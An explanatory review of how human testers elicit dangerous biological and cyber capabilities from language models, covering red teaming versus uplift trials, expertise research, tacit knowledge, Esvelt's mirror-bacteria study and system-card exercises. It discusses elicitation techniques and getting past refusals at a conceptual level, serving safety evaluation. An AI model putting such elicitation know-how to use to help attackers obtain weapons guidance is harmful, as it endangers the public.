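# Does subject-matter expertise without machine learning knowledge help elicit dangerous AI capabilities?

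## What goes into eliciting a dangerous capability?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with software tools. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that many leading developers have committed to running them regularly and that government AI institutes publish their own results. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

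In some tests, a computer asks the model a fixed set of questions and marks the answers. Others depend on people, who try to get harmful help from the model or use it to attempt a task. These people may be virologists with little experience of chatbots, or people who are good at getting around refusals but know little biology. Which of them finds more harmful help, and which finds more dangerous help, depends on several distinctions that the literature does not always make.

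### What a model can do and what it will answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether this potential leads to harm also depends on who is using the model, what they intend, and what filters sit between them and the model.

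Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, rather than what it does when casually asked. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). Testers can observe only performance, so they need elicitation to bring it close to competence.

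In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changing the elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites these results and describes a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

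Developers have an extra reason to try hard to elicit dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy, which commits the company to matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The methods listed in the policy include training the model further on the task, improving prompts, and connecting the model to outside tools.

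Safeguards make dangerous capabilities harder to elicit. They include refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. They change what a model will answer, but may not change what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an old but well-documented example. The model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the training that shaped its behaviour. Yet the version OpenAI launched was much safer in most cases than an early version with minimal safety measures, which OpenAI used to describe the risks.

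A low score on a dangerous-capability test has at least three possible explanations, which McCaslin and colleagues list: the model lacks the capability, the testers elicited it badly, or the safeguards held and nobody tried hard enough to get past them. A refusal is evidence about safeguards but almost no evidence about capability. The version of the model used in a study can therefore affect how testers compare. If it never refuses, skill at getting past refusals makes no difference to the results. If it is heavily guarded, a specialist who gives up at the first refusal may look useless for reasons unrelated to biology.

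### Four kinds of skill

Subject knowledge is training in the hazard's field, such as biology, medicine or computer security. A person can have it without knowing how AI works.

Prompting skill is the practised ability to get useful answers from a language model, including one that tends to refuse. Researchers often treat it as part of "AI literacy", which also includes interpreting the answers and combining the model with other tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of people working with AI. One, from an AI company, expected a complete newcomer to these tools to benefit little from them, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use them. So a group that counts as unskilled this year may no longer count as unskilled next year, even if nobody in it has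 learned any biology.

Machine learning knowledge is the ability to train or modify a model, or to build software around it. Someone can prompt very well without it, but it can determine whether a specialist makes any progress. In a footnote on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that its subject experts found the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions, hard to use effectively to elicit the behaviour they wanted. OpenAI gives only one sentence on this and no figures, but it is a clear case of subject knowledge not being enough because the model had to be handled differently.

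The fourth skill, general research ability, is usually not measured. It means being able to find sources in an unfamiliar field, tell good ones from bad, and combine them into something coherent. People with doctorates in any field usually have it. When scientists outperform members of the public, general research ability may explain part of the gap that readers would credit to subject knowledge.

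Studies also differ in where they draw the line between having and lacking subject knowledge, so the word "novice" in a title reveals very little about what participants knew. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for its "non-experts". For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field.

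### Where subject knowledge enters a test

Asking whether experts help is too coarse, because a test has four points at which subject knowledge can come in.

The first step is to choose the threat, which means deciding which harms to look for and what kind of person might attempt them. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe this as settling "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". A team that picks the wrong threat can miss the capabilities that matter, even if it is very good at elicitation.

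The next step is writing the questions. A specialist can write questions whose answers show whether a model is competent or merely fluent, and a non-specialist can then ask them. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning testers' prompts into automated tests that OpenAI can rerun on later models, so the specialist's knowledge can be reused without the specialist being present.

Another part of elicitation is conversing with the model, which involves asking questions, noticing when an answer is evasive or subtly wrong, and following up. Most people picture this when they imagine an expert testing an AI, and it is where subject knowledge and prompting skill most obviously substitute for or add to each other.

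The last part is grading the answers. A confident, well-organised reply can be nonsense, and it may take a specialist to notice. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI expected graders to need more knowledge as models improve.

A single study can divide these four among different people. Gupta and colleagues worked with CBRN specialists to set the scope of the threats, and specialists graded the results without knowing which group had produced them, but non-experts did all the conversing. A good result from such a study is not evidence about whether specialists converse better than non-experts. If specialists turned out to converse poorly, that would not be a reason to drop them as graders.

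### The worst output and the average gain

Two families of human test supply most of the evidence, and they measure different quantities.

Red teaming means testing a system by playing an adversary who looks for harmful behaviour or capabilities. Gupta and colleagues call its findings "existence proofs" because one sufficiently bad output shows that the model can produce it, however many other attempts failed. Red teaming does not usually assign people at random to work with or without the model, so it doesn't estimate how the model affects people in general. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, red-teaming findings describe the worst case or the tail of the distribution, not what a typical user would encounter.

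An uplift study measures how much better people do, on average, with a model than comparable people do with other resources, usually the internet. Researchers typically assign participants at random to one condition or the other, give everyone the same task, and compare the mean scores. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 such studies with their interviewees, and 15 were randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presupposes an improvement, and some trials find none. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and hard to turn into a measurement. The size of any uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use, so two studies of the same new model can get different results if one allows that group only a search engine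 and the other allows it an older AI model.

A trial can find almost no benefit from using a model while a red team finds an alarming one, and both results can be correct. Suppose one person in twenty gains 60 points out of 100 from a model and the other nineteen gain nothing. The average gain is 3 points, which a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect. But a red team of twenty such people has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one who gains 60 points, and a team of fifty has about a 92 per cent chance.

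A skill can therefore matter for one method and not for the other, because a skill that makes a few testers exceptional without helping most of them improves a red team but barely changes the testers' average performance. Researchers have sometimes combined the two methods. For example, RAND, a policy research institute, randomly assigned red teams to work with or without a model.

### How many hazards, and how bad

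"Finding more" can mean that a larger share of test attempts turn up a hazard (a higher rate) or that the hazards found are more serious (greater severity). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

Suppose two testers each hold 100 conversations with a model. A skilled prompter gets 40 answers that break the developer's rules, all of them vague or wrong. A subject-matter specialist gets four, one of which is accurate and complete enough to be of real use to an attacker. For most safety purposes, the specialist's results matter more, because they include the only answer that would seriously worry a developer. A count of rule-breaking answers would rank the prompter higher, which is the right order for someone repairing a refusal filter.

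Published attack success rates, the usual headline figures in AI red teaming, are also hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argued that many conclusions drawn from these rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurement. Comparisons between kinds of tester seem especially prone to these problems. Left to themselves, specialists and prompters will probably choose different targets and stop at different points, and if they also judge their own results, they will apply different standards of success.

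### The two-by-two design

The cleanest way to measure what each skill contributes is to compare four groups of testers: those with only subject knowledge, only prompting skill, both, or neither. Everyone works on the same model with the same safeguards for the same length of time, and specialists grade the output without knowing which group it came from. The scores in this table are invented. They represent the average severity, out of 100, of the most serious answer each tester obtained.

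| | No prompting skill | Prompting skill |
|---|---|---|
| **No subject knowledge** | N = 20 | P = 24 |
| **Subject knowledge** | S = 22 | B = 60 |

The main effect of a skill is the difference it makes on average, across people who have the other skill and people who lack it:

Main effect of subject knowledge = [(S − N) + (B − P)] ÷ 2 = (2 + 36) ÷ 2 = 19

Main effect of prompting skill = [(P − N) + (B − S)] ÷ 2 = (4 + 38) ÷ 2 = 21

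The interaction effect is the amount by which the benefit of one skill changes when the other is present:

Interaction effect = (B − P) − (S − N) = 36 − 2 = 34

If the effects of the two skills added up, people with both would score 20 + 2 + 4 = 26. They score 60, and the 34-point difference is the interaction between the skills.

A hypothetical study recruits only from the left-hand column, comparing biologists who have hardly used a language model with members of the public who have hardly used one either. It finds a difference of 2 points, well within the noise, and reports that subject knowledge makes no difference. A second study compares skilled prompters with ordinary users, none of them biologists, finds a difference of 4 points, and reports much the same about prompting. Both reports are accurate for the people tested, but the two skills together add 40 points. A null result for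 either skill alone is compatible with a large joint effect, and further studies of those three groups would never reveal it, because none of them has both skills.

Subject-matter expertise and machine learning skill can also interact negatively. If a model's capabilities were so easy to elicit that either skill was enough to elicit them fully, people with both skills would do hardly better than people with one, and the skills would be substitutes. The pattern may well vary between models, since an expert has less to add when a model provides, unprompted, what the expert would have asked for.

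Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times the sample, a rule of thumb given in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. With *n* people in each of four groups and the same standard deviation of scores σ in each, the standard error of a main effect is σ/√*n*, while that of the interaction is 2σ/√*n*. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people. Splitting that sample into four groups leaves about 27 people in each, enough to reliably detect only an interaction larger than about one standard deviation (at the conventional 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power).

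Based on trial runs with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that uplift studies drop formal hypothesis tests and instead describe closely how AI changes what people do. That seems sensible for understanding how one person gets stuck and another does not. But it cannot replace the fourth group, because finding out whether two skills multiply each other's effects requires measuring those effects.

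Besides size, another obstacle is that researchers cannot randomly assign participants a biology degree, the way they can assign access to a model or a course in prompting. The groups with subject knowledge will therefore differ from the others in age, motivation and general research ability, and perhaps in experience with AI. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven AI literacy can be a confounder, a hidden difference that is mistaken for the effect under study. Their interviewees suggested measuring AI literacy at recruitment, balancing the groups on it, or training everyone to a common level.

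An uplift version of the design must also vary whether testers can use the model. A red team's graders assess what the model produced, but an uplift study scores what the person produced, and a biologist who hands in excellent work after an hour with a model might have done the same work without it. Isolating the model's contribution takes a comparison group without the model for each of the four kinds of tester, which makes eight groups in all.

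## What does research on human expertise predict?

Psychologists, sociologists and management researchers have long studied experts, but their experiments did not measure elicitation, so applying the results to it takes some guesswork. The results still give reasons to expect that specialists will be better than other people at some parts of an elicitation test and no better at the rest.

### How experts and beginners see a problem

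Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The students sorted the problems into piles by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. The two groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the PhD students, 8.6 for the undergraduates), and when they sorted the problems a second time, their piles were nearly the same as their first ones.

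The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that called for the same physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The PhD students were also slower at first, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30, possibly because they had to work out more about each problem before placing it.

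Chi and colleagues then asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could about problems such as those involving an inclined plane. The novices mostly listed things to find out, such as the angle and the mass of the block. The experts named solution methods and the conditions under which each would work.

The experts inferred more than the novices did from the same words. When eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that they thought affected a problem's difficulty, the graduate students' choices were nearly always a subset of the novices'. But one physicist, reading about a block dropped onto a spring, recognised a "before and after" situation, although the problem did not describe it that way.

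These studies were small, and some parts involved only two people at each level. Later work makes the contrast less stark. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts relied mainly on underlying principles but still did worse when problems resembled each other on the surface. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh) repeated the sorting exercise with whole classes and found a much wider spread of expertise among the beginners than the original study did.

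If the basic finding carries over, a specialist using a language model should ask about what determines whether an approach will work, and should notice when a recommended method does not suit the situation. A beginner could ask about every term in the same answer and still miss the mismatch. The specialist's advantage would shrink with a model that can infer the underlying problem from a clumsy description, because the model would then do the sorting that the undergraduates could not.

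Expertise of this kind may also be a disadvantage. One of the physicists named a candidate principle after reading, on average, only a fifth of each problem. Chi and colleagues argue that classifying a problem early restricts the search to a few promising methods, much as a strong chess player considers only a few moves. This saves time if the classification is right, but a specialist who has misjudged the problem may never try the right method.

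### When outsiders do better

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, but outside solvers solved 49 of the 166.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their expertise on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it), with 4 at the boundary. After adjusting for hours of effort, familiarity with similar problems and who chose to enter, they found that each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent.

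One problem, about a food-grade polymer, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist. Each used an approach that was routine in their own field but new to the firm.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these stories suggest. The 3.3 per cent figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the p-value for the effect of distance rose from 0.05 to 0.11 when the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams.

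These outsiders were not beginners. About 65 per cent of the respondents held doctorates, and they had picked problems they thought they could solve. Their average distance rating was 2.9, so the typical entrant worked inside their field or near its edge. Jeppesen and Lakhani caution that the benefit of distance may reverse further out, among people who would never have entered because they saw no connection to their own work. Most winners also drew on solutions they or others had already developed.

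Scientists at the firms also helped write the problem statements and decided which answers worked. The firms generally posted problems their own staff had failed to solve, so the study provides little evidence about how insiders and outsiders would compare on a problem neither had tried.

The most plausible lesson for red teaming is that scientists from neighbouring fields will sometimes find a hazard that the specialists did not think to look for. They need not be better on average, because a red team needs only one sufficiently bad output, just as a firm in the study usually needed only one working solution from about ten submissions. But the study gives no reason to expect the same of people without scientific training. A language model is also trained on text from many fields, so it may supply some of the outside perspective, leaving human outsiders less to add.

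### Explaining to someone who knows less

Writing a prompt means explaining a task, and experts are not always good at explaining. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, had experts and beginners write or give instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. In a second study, novices taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions than novices taught by experts.

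In the same study, novices who had learned from experts did better than the others when they moved on to a different task in the same field, although the earlier result is often cited as proof that experts teach badly. The abstract explanations that had made the first circuit harder to wire seem to have helped with the next one.

*Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing* (Lachner and Nückles, 2013) found a similar benefit in medicine. The study randomly assigned 68 students, most of them in their first semester of medicine or biology, to read an explanation of a heart infection written by either an experienced cardiologist or a fifth-year medical student. On questions that required applying the explanation to other conditions, students who read a cardiologist's explanation averaged 5.44 out of 9, compared with 3.63 for those who read a medical student's, a gap of about one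 standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions.

Lachner and Nückles credit the coherence of the cardiologists' explanations, which contained fewer concepts but connected them better. But they chose the most coherent explanations by cardiologists and the least coherent ones by students, so the gap between a typical cardiologist and a typical student is probably smaller.

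The novices in Hinds and colleagues' study struggled partly because they lacked the abstractions that the experts were using, whereas a capable language model has been trained on most of a specialist's vocabulary. A terse, technical prompt that would baffle a first-year student might therefore work very well with a model. Specialists are also likely to leave out details that seem too obvious to mention, which could still cause trouble because the model would lack information about the equipment, purpose or constraints they have in mind.

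Specialists may be slow to notice such omissions. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that expertise makes people more confident that they can explain things, and that they are surprised by how little they understand after attempting full explanations. More educated people judged themselves accurately on most topics, except those related to their own area of study. A specialist who gets a poor answer may therefore conclude that the model lacks the capability, when the prompt left out something necessary.

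### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Some of what experts know may never appear in a prompt or a model's training data because nobody has put it into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. Although the design was public and the builders were trained physicists, the only laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

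Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this argument to nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents alone do not convey it effectively. In The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

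If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a state could have all the relevant documents and still struggle to build a weapon. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the things a state would need include materials, scientists and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Some of the necessary know-how may belong to an organisation rather than to any one person in it.

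Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts an experiment that suggests the opposite. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapon design and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but nobody built their design, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought were hardest to acquire.

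The dispute has since moved to biology and AI. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND report, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they conclude that a model can describe the main elements of success in words.

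Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about a virus-production task and judged the guidance accurate. This is evidence that text contains at least some of the relevant knowledge. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because Brent and McKelvey held the conversations and nobody carried out the instructions. Someone with less training might not have asked the same questions or recognised a bad answer.

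In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue instead that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

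Evidence of how easily people learn laboratory skills includes the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills. But most of these students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone learning alone, which is the case in dispute. Trials that put beginners to work in a real laboratory give more direct evidence on that case.

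Jia and colleagues agree with the older literature that some expertise takes years to acquire and is hard to pass on. They disagree with it about whether a dangerous outcome depends on such expertise. The answer depends on the task and is unlikely to be the same for all of biology.

If essential know-how is missing from text, a model trained on text will leave gaps in its answers that only someone with practical experience is likely to notice. Specialists would then help elicitation most by judging the output. If most of the know-how can be put into words, a persistent beginner could in principle get it from the model by asking enough questions, and the gap between beginners and specialists should narrow as models improve.

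### Untrained people writing prompts

Early studies found that untrained people were bad at writing prompts. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave people without AI training a prototype tool for designing chatbots. GPT-3 was a typical model at the time. The participants tried ideas as they came up instead of testing prompts systematically, drew broad conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would.

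A biology degree doesn't obviously prevent these mistakes, although scientists may be more used to changing one thing at a time. On this evidence, a specialist new to language models could know exactly what to look for and still give up on a prompt that needed only a small change.

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, tested 120 beginning programmers at three academic institutions. The students struggled to write and edit prompts that produced working code, even though the problems suited their level and a computer checked the results. They could tell when an answer was wrong without necessarily knowing how to get a better one.

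*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether students' prompts fail because students lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. The researchers altered the vocabulary in the prompts to see whether the results changed, and traced how students revised prompts that had failed. Poor vocabulary was associated with failure but did little to cause it. Success depended on whether the prompt contained the necessary information, and students often got stuck making trivial edits.

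This favors specialists more than the 2023 study does, because a specialist is more likely than a beginner to have the missing information. It also suggests that "prompting skill" includes at least two abilities. One is telling the model enough about the problem, which depends heavily on subject knowledge. Subject knowledge helps little with the other, which is knowing how models behave, including when to rephrase, when to start again and what to do about a refusal.

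Wording probably matters less than it did in 2023, since recent models are much better at following plain instructions. Missing information should remain a problem for longer, though a model can fill some of the gaps by asking clarifying questions or looking things up. None of these three studies gave the same untrained people both an old model and a new one, which would test this directly. Their tasks were also harmless, so they provide little evidence about how well people cope with a model that refuses. At least one practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed still expected practice to matter.

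### Four rival predictions

The older research supports four predictions about specialists and language models. A study of elicitation could find evidence for or against each of them.

| Prediction | What a study should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Specialists ask better questions | Among people with equal prompting skill, specialists get more serious output from the same model |
| Specialists catch errors | Specialists reject more of the model's wrong answers, and their advantage shrinks as the model makes fewer mistakes |
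| Outsiders search more widely | Adding scientists from other fields turns up kinds of hazard that specialists missed, even if the outsiders' average score is lower |
| Prompting is a separate skill | Specialists who are new to language models do little better than beginners, and practice with models improves their results without any further training in the subject |

The first and last predictions are compatible if subject knowledge helps only after a person has learned to use the model well. That would produce a large interaction like the one in the two-by-two example. The predictions conflict if specialists do well on their first day with a model. In that case, either prompting skill never mattered much or the model has become good enough that it no longer does.

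Asking better questions and catching errors are harder to tell apart, because the same specialist usually does both. A study that scores only the final answers can show that specialists have an advantage, but not where it comes from. Grading the model's replies as well would help. If specialists and beginners received equally good replies but the specialists handed in better answers, better questions were probably not the reason. The specialists may have discarded the model's mistakes or already known the answer.

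## Does knowing the threat draw more out of a model?

A biologist who tests a model is threat-aware if they already know the particular hazard that the test targets, and threat-naive if they have training in the field but do not know that hazard. A threat-aware expert can tell at once whether the model has got the hazard right, which someone searching for a new weapon could not do.

### Twelve biologists and one informed tester

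*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested this with a direct comparison. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote a 299-page report warning that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, could be catastrophic. He ran his experiment before the report came out in December 2024, so its analysis could not have been in any model's training data.

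Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, and gave them an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such an organism. He randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, and web search. The other two had only web search. He then questioned Sonnet himself, trying not to give away anything that would earn marks, and did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. He stopped after 15 minutes and submitted each model's own summary of the conversation.

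The scoring scheme came from the unpublished report and rewarded correct predictions and explanations. For comparison, Esvelt scored the most relevant article on the public web, a 2010 piece in WIRED magazine.

| Who asked | What they used | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten threat-naive biologists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search | 28.5 (average) |
| Two threat-naive biologists | Web search only | 43.5 (average) |
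| Nobody | The 2010 magazine article | 36 |
| Esvelt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.2 |
| Esvelt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 5 |

The biologists with Sonnet scored no better, on average, than the old article. The highest-scoring participant had drawn on that article and on Wikipedia. The web-only group had a higher average, but this is almost no evidence that Sonnet lowered people's scores, because comparing ten people with two can reliably detect only a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations or more (at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power).

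### What the informed tester did differently

The biologists most often went wrong because Sonnet confidently made a false claim that made the hazard look implausible. They appear to have largely accepted its first answers. Esvelt instead asked the model to extrapolate, give examples and reconsider, whether or not its last answer was correct. He also kept the conversation on topic, which he concedes almost certainly raised his score.

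The trained biologists did not catch the mistake, even though spotting errors is one of the main things subject knowledge should help with. They had little reason to challenge Sonnet's answer, because it matched what most specialists would have believed. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article in the journal Science had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could thrive in the wild, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation.

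Haiku kept giving the same wrong conclusion even when Esvelt repeatedly asked it to explain itself and give examples. He could perhaps have corrected it outright, but then he would have been supplying the answer.

### Four stages and an early warning

Based on these results, Esvelt proposed that models pass through four stages for a given threat. He says a model "discloses" a threat if it identifies the threat and reasons correctly about how it would cause harm.

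| Stage | Who can get the model to disclose the threat | Example for mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even a threat-aware expert | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 2 | A threat-aware expert | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3 | A threat-naive expert as well | None found |
| 4 | An unskilled person as well | None found |

Threat-aware experts should be able to elicit anything from a model that threat-naive experts can, because they can ask the same questions. They should therefore uncover a threat no later than anyone else does. If there is a gap between stages 2 and 3, developers can use that time to add safeguards before the model, or its successor, starts giving the idea to people who did not already have it.

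Nobody knows how long that gap is, and it could be zero. Esvelt himself says that the stages are probably points on a gradient, that a model may be at different stages for different threats, and that a new generation of models could jump from stage 1 to stage 3, or from 2 to 4. An even smaller trial by a developer that knew about the forthcoming report suggested that another leading model had also failed to reach stage 3. Supporting the early-warning claim would require watching a series of models move through the stages on the same threat, which nobody had yet done. A difference between two models on one threat is mainly evidence that the larger model reasons better.

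Threat-aware testing also can't warn about hazards that nobody has thought of, which are the ones where a model's ideas would be most dangerous. If a few scientists know of a threat and keep it private, a record of the test conversation could reveal it. Esvelt suggests that developers invite such scientists to test new models in secure environments. A cheaper option would be to have one model hold a wide range of conversations and a second model, trained by a biologist to recognise a single private threat, check the transcripts.

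### Other explanations for the gap

The early-warning argument doesn't depend on why Esvelt scored 52 points higher than the biologists. His knowledge of the threat could explain the gap, but so could several other factors.

Esvelt may have given the model hints without meaning to. Haiku's score is some evidence against this, because a small model could have repeated the conclusion if his prompts had contained it. But Sonnet may have used a faint hint that Haiku could not, and Esvelt acknowledges that he cannot be sure he helped both models equally.

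A tester who knows the right answer can influence the result even with neutral questions, by stopping when the model gives that answer. Suppose a model gets a hazard right in 30 per cent of independent attempts. A threat-aware tester who asks it to try up to five times has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing the right answer, and will recognise it. A threat-naive tester who asks five times will see, on average, one or two right answers among three or four wrong ones, and will have to choose between them. Esvelt reduced this problem by asking for reappraisals whether or not the model's answers were accurate, but he still decided which lines of discussion to pursue.

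Prompting skill is an equally plausible explanation. Esvelt had worked with Anthropic on evaluations and co-founded SecureBio, so he was very probably more used to questioning models than the people he recruited. The experiment included neither a practised prompter unaware of the threat nor a threat-aware biologist new to chatbots. If the ten biologists had been told to keep challenging the model, they might have closed much of the gap without learning anything about mirror bacteria.

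The scoring may also have added to the difference. One copy of Sonnet extracted the relevant phrases from each response and five others graded them, so Sonnet was grading its own summary alongside people's answers. The scoring scheme supplied the correct conclusions, which limits any bias, but a model might still favour phrasing that resembles its own. A summary that lists every point discussed could also outscore a person's shorter answer, even if the conversations behind them were equally good. These effects can't explain the whole difference, because Haiku's summary was scored the same way and got almost no points.

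The study tested only one threat and one prompter who knew about it, so it cannot show how much of the gap each of these causes explains. It does show that Sonnet could reason correctly about the hazard and that ten biologists, with an hour each, did not elicit that reasoning. A developer that had relied on those ten would have underestimated the model.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. An exact repeat is no longer possible, because the report has been public since December 2024 and recent models have probably trained on it. A new version would need another hazard that is serious, well understood by a few people and still secret.

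Esvelt (2025), in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a presentation to California lawmakers in May 2025, described what he considered the first stage 3 behaviour he had seen: a newer model, while designing a hazard, used a biological fact that he did not know. This was a single case with no comparison group, and Esvelt, who has studied such threats for years, is not a typical threat-naive expert. He also said that models had so far given most people little help, probably both because the models made too many errors and because users were not yet skilled at drawing out the relevant information. The second reason suggests that prompting skill may have mattered in his own experiment.

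The closest comparisons on newer models come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists in virology or in defence against chemical and biological weapons to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model without safeguards. Most produced a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps. Ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours for a similar task. Outside graders found that none of the biologists' plans was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed.

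The graders also noticed that the model had elaborated some of these biologists' unworkable ideas without questioning them. That resembles the earlier experiment, in which a mistaken premise went uncorrected because nobody in the conversation challenged it. But Anthropic did not design the specialists' and biologists' exercises to be compared. The specialists rated their own scenarios, whereas independent experts graded the ten biologists' plans, and the two groups differed in much more than their knowledge of particular threats.

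The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports mixed evidence. In chemistry tests, Anthropic observed that the model provided more capability to people with more expertise who put more effort into elicitation, but it did not measure this relationship. In a defensive exercise on a crop disease, however, subject knowledge seemed to add little. Each of six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and three were generalist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility.

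With only six teams, generalists would take both of the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team in the exercise also knew what the threat was and had a skilled prompter, which removed two of the differences that may have produced Esvelt's gap. The results are therefore compatible, because specialist training may matter less once everyone knows what to look for and has help with the model. Gupta and colleagues also gave their non-experts a hazard and a target, based on real attackers, so their study doesn't test whether a non-expert could have found the threat.

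Anthropic repeated the crop-disease exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with five biologists. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing small technical problems, including a trade-off missing from the model's output.

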